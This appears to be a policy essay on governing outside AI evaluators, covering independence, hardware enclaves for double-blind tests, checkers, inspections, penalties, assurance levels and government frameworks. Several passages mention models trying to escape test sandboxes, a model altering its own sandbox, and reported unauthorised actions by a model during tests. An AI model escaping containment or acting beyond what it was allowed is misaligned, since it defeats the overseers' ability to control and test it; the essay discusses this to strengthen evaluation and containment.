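Independence is hard to define in such a small industry. In other fields, an auditor that gets more than 10 or 15 percent of its annual fees from one client may count as too dependent on it. An AI evaluator paid equally by six developers would get about 17 percent from each and exceed both limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that AI may need a higher threshold.

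Evaluators' independence is also politically disputed. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety research. Published criteria for competence and conflicts of interest would give both sides something specific to argue about, though they wouldn't end such disputes.

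### Enclaves for AI evaluation

A statistical office's research enclave is a monitored workplace. In AI evaluation, "enclave" usually means something different, a protected environment inside computer chips that encrypts data in memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read them. Google, AVERI, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined used one in their double-blind pilot. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it works:

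1. One party starts the enclave, and the chip produces a signed hash of the software running inside it.
2. Both parties check that the hash matches the software they agreed to use.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads its questions. Each also submits its code for the other to approve. They can black out secret passages if a tool confirms that the hidden code calls only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
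4. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever party they have chosen.

AVERI used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on questions that no model had processed before. OpenMined ran an earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK institute in 2024, using GPT-2, a model public since 2019, and five rows of a biology dataset. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes GPT-2 as a stand-in for Anthropic's own models.

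An enclave hides each side's confidential information from the other and adds less than 5 percent to computing costs. The larger burden is people's time, since Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. An enclave therefore reduces what an access agreement has to cover, but the parties still need an agreement.

The pilot also required more trust in Google than the word "double-blind" implies. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. AVERI knew and accepted that it could not inspect all the code that ran the model. Google's own service verified the chip's signature, so an independent verifier would make the arrangement more convincing.

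Hardware enclaves suit a fixed list of questions better than open-ended attacks, because they also hide misuse from the developer.

Another difference from official statistics is that a model with access to software tools may try to escape its test environment, whereas tax records stay where ONS puts them. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could help, because a model that altered its own sandbox would change the hash and halt the test. This safeguard would not have prevented the incidents at Irregular if both parties had approved a setup with an open internet connection. Tests of agents would still need containment practices like those Anthropic now asks evaluators to follow.

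The largest models also need many linked chips, a setup the pilot did not try. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data and plans to use the results to inform voluntary standards.

### Independent checkers and inspectors

Output checking is fairly neutral at the ONS, because the staff who check a table gain nothing by blocking an unwelcome finding about wages. An AI developer that checks an evaluation has a conflict of interest, because it is reviewing criticism of its own product.

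An outside checker could reduce the conflict. The developer would propose redactions, and the checker would accept only those that met agreed grounds. The AI Evaluator Forum suggests suitable grounds in its open letter: intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. The Forum also wants a time limit on the process.

The checker's job would be harder than it is at ONS. Statisticians there can start with a minimum count of ten, but no such threshold can determine whether a sentence reveals a trade secret. The checker would often depend on the developer to explain what a competitor could learn, and would be one more party that might leak. The workload would at least be far smaller than UK Biobank's, since METR published only seven reports covering OpenAI models in almost two years. A small panel could handle that number, but it would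 have to work quickly, because with a six-week wait like the Census Bureau's, a warning about a new model might appear after its release.

Inspections have a simpler justification. An inspector who tried to open a public website from inside one of Irregular's test environments would probably have found the open connection. In the United States, inspectors do much the same when they check that a computer used for lent education records is offline.

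An evaluator may rebuild its test environment for every new challenge, so an inspector who visits in March learns little about the environment used in April. An automatic connection test before each run would be more useful, with occasional visits to confirm that the evaluator runs the test, closes former employees' accounts and deletes material it no longer needs. Inspectors would see private test questions and perhaps other developers' secrets, so they shouldn't work for a developer. If the accreditor carried out inspections, an evaluator with six clients could have one visit instead of six. Even so, a small laboratory might lose several working days to each visit.

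### Graded penalties and a public record

An AI developer could easily publish a scale of penalties like the Census Bureau's, so that testers would know what to expect. A tester who accidentally sent a report to the wrong colleague and disclosed the mistake the same day might get a warning, while one who sold a login would lose access permanently.

A published scale of penalties, with a procedure for applying them, would also help outsiders tell a penalty from an ordinary business decision. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before its release, weeks after AISI had reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 during its tests. Anthropic said it was working to expand access to the new model. It may have acted out of caution while AISI repaired its test environment. There is no evidence that it meant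 to punish the institute, but without a published scale or procedure, outsiders have little basis for judging.

The same suspension can do more damage in AI than in genomics. A geneticist who loses access for three months can usually resume the project afterwards, but an evaluator might miss the whole period before a model's release. A developer may also benefit from a critic's absence, whereas NIH has no obvious reason to keep a geneticist out. An outside reviewer, like the one that could have settled the Cathedral dispute, could decide within days whether a suspension should continue. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends quick, independent mediation for disputes over access, though not specifically for penalties.

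A public record of violations like NIH's, which lets outsiders compare cases, would cost little to run and could be the most useful of these ideas. But anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI. dbGaP has so many users that "a researcher emailed unencrypted data" could describe almost any of them, whereas so few firms test unreleased models for hacking ability that most people in the field could identify the firm from "a cybersecurity evaluator left a sandbox connected to the internet." Publishing a violation could also help attackers if the flaw had not been fixed.

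One solution would be to publish each case after a fixed delay, perhaps 90 days, and accept that readers will sometimes guess who was involved. The record should also cover developers' violations, such as ending access early or demanding a redaction on grounds the agreement does not allow. Otherwise, evaluators would look like the only source of risk. Developers may resist this, but evaluators who must disclose their own violations can fairly expect developers to do the same.

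### Assurance levels

Lighter access can justify lighter rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* offers a possible scale in its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be about a company's safety claims. The AALs cover more than Charnock and colleagues' access levels, which include only what an evaluator gets to see and for how long, because they also consider how the auditor works and how much the auditor accepts without checking.

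| Level | What the audit involves | Estimated cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months on one system, relying heavily on the company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 | Possible already |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months; interviews, internal documents and repeats of some company tests | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
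| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous checks designed to catch deliberate deception, with surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assumed large investments soon. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack, but the auditor could not rule out that the company had hidden a more dangerous model.

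The demands on auditors rise with the level. AAL-1 requires them to disclose conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds accreditation and waiting periods for staff who move between auditor and company, and AAL-3 requires funding from someone other than the audited company. An access agreement could similarly increase security duties with the level of access, so that a group that sends a fixed list of questions to a model with its safeguards on would face much lighter checks than a team that reads internal documents for a year.

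### What governments are building

The European Union has gone furthest towards judging evaluators themselves. Its code of practice calls for "qualified independent" evaluators but leaves the meaning of those words fairly open. In July 2026 the EU's AI Office presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says evaluators should have relevant expertise and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

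The scores would help the AI Office decide how much weight to give a developer's outside evaluations when it checks compliance with the AI Act. A scoring system is weaker than a licensing system, since the office has not said that a low score would bar an evaluator from working. But a developer would have little reason to hire an evaluator whose results the regulator discounts. The office says its views may change. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) also says the workshop would not set requirements for experts whom the Commission itself appoints to evaluate models.

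The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes whose ten members include the EU, Japan, Kenya, the UK and the US, finished its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. The guidance, *Best Practice*, covers methods for automated tests in which software grades a model's answers. It doesn't cover red teaming, most problems specific to testing agents, or secrecy, vetting and penalties. But its advice to keep full logs and record whether safeguards were on would help with enforcement, because an investigator would need those records after an incident. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will pay particular attention to agents next.

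The US government has a framework for testing models before release, but has not published it. President Trump ordered it in June 2026. Newsday (2026) reported that the government would be able to examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, and that participation would be voluntary for developers. Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed the large developers a few days later. Semafor expected it to mirror evaluations already under way, and noted that companies left out of the briefing would find it hard to decide whether to join.

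*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to release the framework's text. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. Some secrecy about test questions is reasonable, but the basic rules on confidentiality, security and appeals should be public because evaluators can't prepare to meet conditions they haven't seen.

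A separate agreement is less specific. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai objects that the accord does not define who may conduct the assessments or what independence requires, so a thorough audit and a superficial one could both satisfy it. Her company sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter definitions, but she is right that the accord leaves these terms undefined.

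The six companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), they have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. On that timetable they will choose auditors before settling the standards, which makes it difficult to know what expertise to hire.

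Binding rules may follow. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, has a section on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

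### Would heavier rules favour a few approved evaluators?

Every measure borrowed from the data systems adds a fixed cost. Suppose accreditation, insurance and inspections cost an evaluator $100,000 a year. A firm with $5 million in income would spend 2 percent of it on them, while a university group with $200,000 would spend half and probably give up. Developers would then choose from a few approved firms that know them well and depend on them for work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

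Relying on fewer evaluators would also weaken security. Irregular's mistake affected four developers at once. If a stricter system left only three evaluators in business, such failures could become rarer, but each could affect more developers.

Supporters of accreditation can reply that developers already favour a few evaluators by private choice. With published criteria, a newcomer would at least know what it had to achieve. Supporters can also point to ways of making entry easier. ONS lets less experienced researchers work under a fully accredited colleague, and *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting people without accreditation do limited work on an audit. It describes academics as a large source of new auditors. A small group could also use an accredited organisation's secure environment, much as an economist books a SafePod instead of building a secure room.

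This reply seems persuasive only if the rules depend on the level of access and someone other than the developers pays for accreditation. Even then, an accredited newcomer would need a developer to grant it access. The AI Evaluator Forum asks each company to embed several evaluation organisations and let them report where their conclusions differ. That would do more for competition than accrediting more evaluators that no developer hires.
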